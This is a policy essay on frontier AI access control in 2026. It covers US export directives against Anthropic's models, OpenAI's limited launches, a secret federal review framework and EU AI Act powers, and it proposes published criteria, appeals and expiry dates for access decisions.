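Accounts differ on who chose the customers. AsiaOne reported that the Trump administration approved them, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two unnamed sources who say officials were deciding which companies could get the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases. But on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad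 launch. If a company limits a launch at the government's request and then waits for officials to agree to a wider one, the government is approving the release.

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had added a classifier to block the reported technique. It also made four commitments:

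- to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to help develop a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic says the commitments combine work it was already doing with new proposals, so it isn't clear how many the government demanded. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners, including those abroad.

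Two think tanks with different politics reached the same conclusion about these events. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the result as an involuntary system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

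This exposes a weakness in Just Security's prediction that the courts would block a permit system with no basis in statute. A court can only rule if somebody sues. OpenAI had little to challenge because it had received a request, and it had just seen its main rival lose two products in one evening.

### Has the government adopted a formal procedure?

Officials finished the voluntary review framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the public still didn't know which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center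 for American Progress article, so the two pieces aren't independent criticisms.

Keeping the rules secret affects some developers more than others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the government to publish the rules.

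On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent external audit and oversight by their boards. These promises may make the models safer, but they don't settle who can use the models.

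CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed that by 31 January 2027 they would set minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

The administration may still propose binding rules. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February, to report. According to media reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter covers standards for advanced models and whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches. Clayton said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to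 MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

Congress may also act. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to oversee AI companies, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the form of this oversight is still unclear.

The government's steps have had very different legal force:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | Binding? |
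|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI tests of unreleased models | Agreements with developers | No |
| 2 June | Executive order on frontier models | The president's general authority | Not on developers |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Yes |
| 26 June | Exemption for approved Mythos 5 users | The same export powers | Yes |
| 26 June | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | A request | No |
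| August | Secret review framework | The June executive order | No, according to the order |
| 29 September | White House accord | None | No |

### What the European Commission can do

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

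The Commission has to state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can move faster in an emergency. Anthropic had 90 minutes in June. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but the act doesn't let it make an American company offer one there.

### The case for leaving it to companies

A developer knows its model better than anyone else, sees how customers use it, and can cut them off within minutes. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, though no law required it to. A government that had to write a rule first would probably have taken months, and attackers might have had the model by then.

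But a developer that chooses users also chooses which businesses get an advantage. JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike were among the first to use Mythos Preview, while rival banks and security companies had no way to apply. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for every choice, but the rival companies' customers had to take its word for that.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more since April about who qualifies for their programmes, which weakens the complaint that they keep their criteria secret. They still say little about how they weigh one application against another. The companies also lack information that a government may have, such as whether an apparently ordinary security firm is working for a foreign intelligence service.

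Each refusal is more serious because there are few developers. If Anthropic and OpenAI both turn down an honest researcher, the researcher may have no other source of an equally capable model. That is a reason to let governments or independent bodies set the rules, as Shevlane proposed.

### The case for government control

A government can apply the same rule to every developer under its authority, including a careless one that would otherwise sell to anybody. It can use secret intelligence to assess applicants. It can also help people whom no developer has a commercial reason to serve. The June order, for example, directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

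Anthropic's own warnings strengthened the case for government involvement, because a company that calls its model too dangerous for the public can hardly expect the government to let it make every decision about that model. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought this had alarmed officials too much, though he accepted that it was partly true.

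The problem in June was how the government decided who got access. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, said the administration was choosing users company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

A government can use decisions made this way as leverage. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Because the government gave no detailed reasons for the directive, outsiders can't rule out that officials issued it to punish Anthropic. None of this proves that they did, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

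The risk extends beyond one company or one president. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives its own party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party. An administration could also hold back one developer's model while letting a favoured rival launch.

Political control can also affect the technical advice. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, though he had given up his shares to take the post. Governments need to guard against conflicts of interest, but most people who understand frontier models have worked for the few companies that build them.

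### Published rules and automated checks

OpenAI proposed a different approach in April, when it argued against deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It would publish what an applicant has to prove, automate as much of the checking as possible and admit everyone who passes.

This approach can serve far more people than a list drawn up by hand. Thousands of security professionals had joined OpenAI's Daybreak programme by November, while the first version of GPT-5.6 went to about 20 customers. Published rules also make favouritism easier to spot, because a rejected applicant can compare the decision with the criteria.

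Granting access by published criteria relies on checks that can fail, as the fault in OpenAI's identity verification showed. Attackers can also study the criteria and prepare documents that meet them. OpenAI went back to hand-picking who could use GPT-6 Cyber.

Somebody also has to write the rules. OpenAI wrote its own and can change them, so it still decides who gets access even though it publishes them. Publishing the rules does make arbitrary decisions harder, and would for a government too.

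Legislators and developers should probably share the decision. Legislators should set limits on who can restrict access to a model and for what reasons. Developers should apply published criteria to most users, since they run the systems that check and monitor those users. For the few uses that could endanger many people, such as authorised attacks on power grids, developers should also consult the government, as Anthropic already does.

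### Users and governments abroad

People outside the United States have the least influence over these decisions. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained at the G7 summit in June that the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next". He said this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were at the lunch where he spoke.

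Businesses have a similar worry. A foreign company that builds an important product on an American model could lose access to the model in an evening, as Anthropic's customers did. American companies with foreign staff face part of the same risk. In July, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) linked the US decisions to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without needing another country's permission.

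The US government has some reason to treat foreign users differently. It can investigate and prosecute a company in Texas much more easily than one abroad, and a foreign intelligence service may be able to force a company in its own country to hand over its access. These concerns support rules for particular countries or organisations, but not a licence requirement that applies equally to a Canadian law firm and a Russian spy agency.

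Broad exclusion can also make Americans less safe. Much of the software that American hospitals and banks run on includes code from people in other countries, and their fixes protect American users too. Anthropic had invited foreign organisations into Project Glasswing ten days before the directive, but the National Law Review reported that access to Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions in July.

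Conner also asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. This matters because the British institute AISI has produced much of the best independent evidence about threshold models. If the framework keeps new models from AISI, Americans will also know less about them.

Foreign customers who don't trust that they will keep access to American models can turn to Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that US limits could help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. That figure overstates their share of the whole market because OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around on price, but those customers are also the ones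 who could leave American providers most easily.

### What a fair procedure would need

Applicants should be able to find out what they have to prove. A decision-maker who refuses them access, or takes away a model they already use, should give reasons specific enough for them to respond to. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear appeals. Restrictions should have an end date, and an outside body should check how the whole system works.

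No current arrangement clearly has all of these features:

| Arrangement | Published criteria | Reasons | Appeal | Expiry date | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Yes, in outline | Not for failed identity checks | Support staff can't overturn a failed check; some can reapply | None announced | None announced for access decisions |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Yes, in detail | Unclear | Unclear | None announced | METR can report on company practices |
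| US export directive of 12 June | No | No details, according to Anthropic | Limited court challenge | None announced | Courts, within limits |
| US review framework | Secret | Secret | The order creates no enforceable rights | 30 days, for the first stage only | Unclear |
| EU powers over models | Yes, in law | Required | EU courts | None fixed | EU courts |

A government can easily provide criteria and reasons for its access decisions. Even when the evidence is secret, it can say which ability worries it and what a developer would have to change. It can keep its test questions classified and still publish the deadlines, the kinds of model covered and how it chooses trusted partners.

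Appeals carry some risk because dishonest applicants can use them too. Suppose a programme has wrongly rejected 1,000 honest applicants and correctly rejected 40 attackers. Half of the honest applicants appeal, and the reviewers admit 80% of those. All 40 attackers appeal, and 5% of them succeed:

- honest users admitted on appeal: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 400
- attackers admitted on appeal: 40 × 0.05 = 2

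The appeals are worthwhile if the harm an attacker does is less than 200 times the good an honest user does. That is probably true of most defensive tools. For the most dangerous abilities, where the ratio may be much higher, appeals should go to reviewers who ask for new evidence and meet the applicant.

Restrictions on access should have an expiry date, so that the decision-maker has to justify them again as conditions change. The release of a comparable open-weight model, for example, should prompt a review. An emergency order should last only days unless the government gives written reasons, and a longer restriction should end after a few months unless somebody renews it.

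The US government could do part of this under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests in a Mondaq article that the Commerce Department could publish a control in a temporary category for newly identified technologies. The department would then be telling every developer which technical features cause concern, instead of telling one company by letter. Controls in that category normally lapse after a year unless the department extends them or moves the technology to a permanent category.

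Outside review is harder to arrange because the reviewers may need to see trade secrets and classified intelligence. Courts can handle both, but they are slow and usually can't act until someone sues. Congress could give a standing body with security clearance the power to examine any restriction within days, whether a company or the government imposed it. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts when the government restricts a model, and possibly a power for Congress to override the decision. Its proposals would cover government orders like the one in June but not a developer's refusal to give a customer access, so an honest researcher whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away would still need somewhere to appeal.
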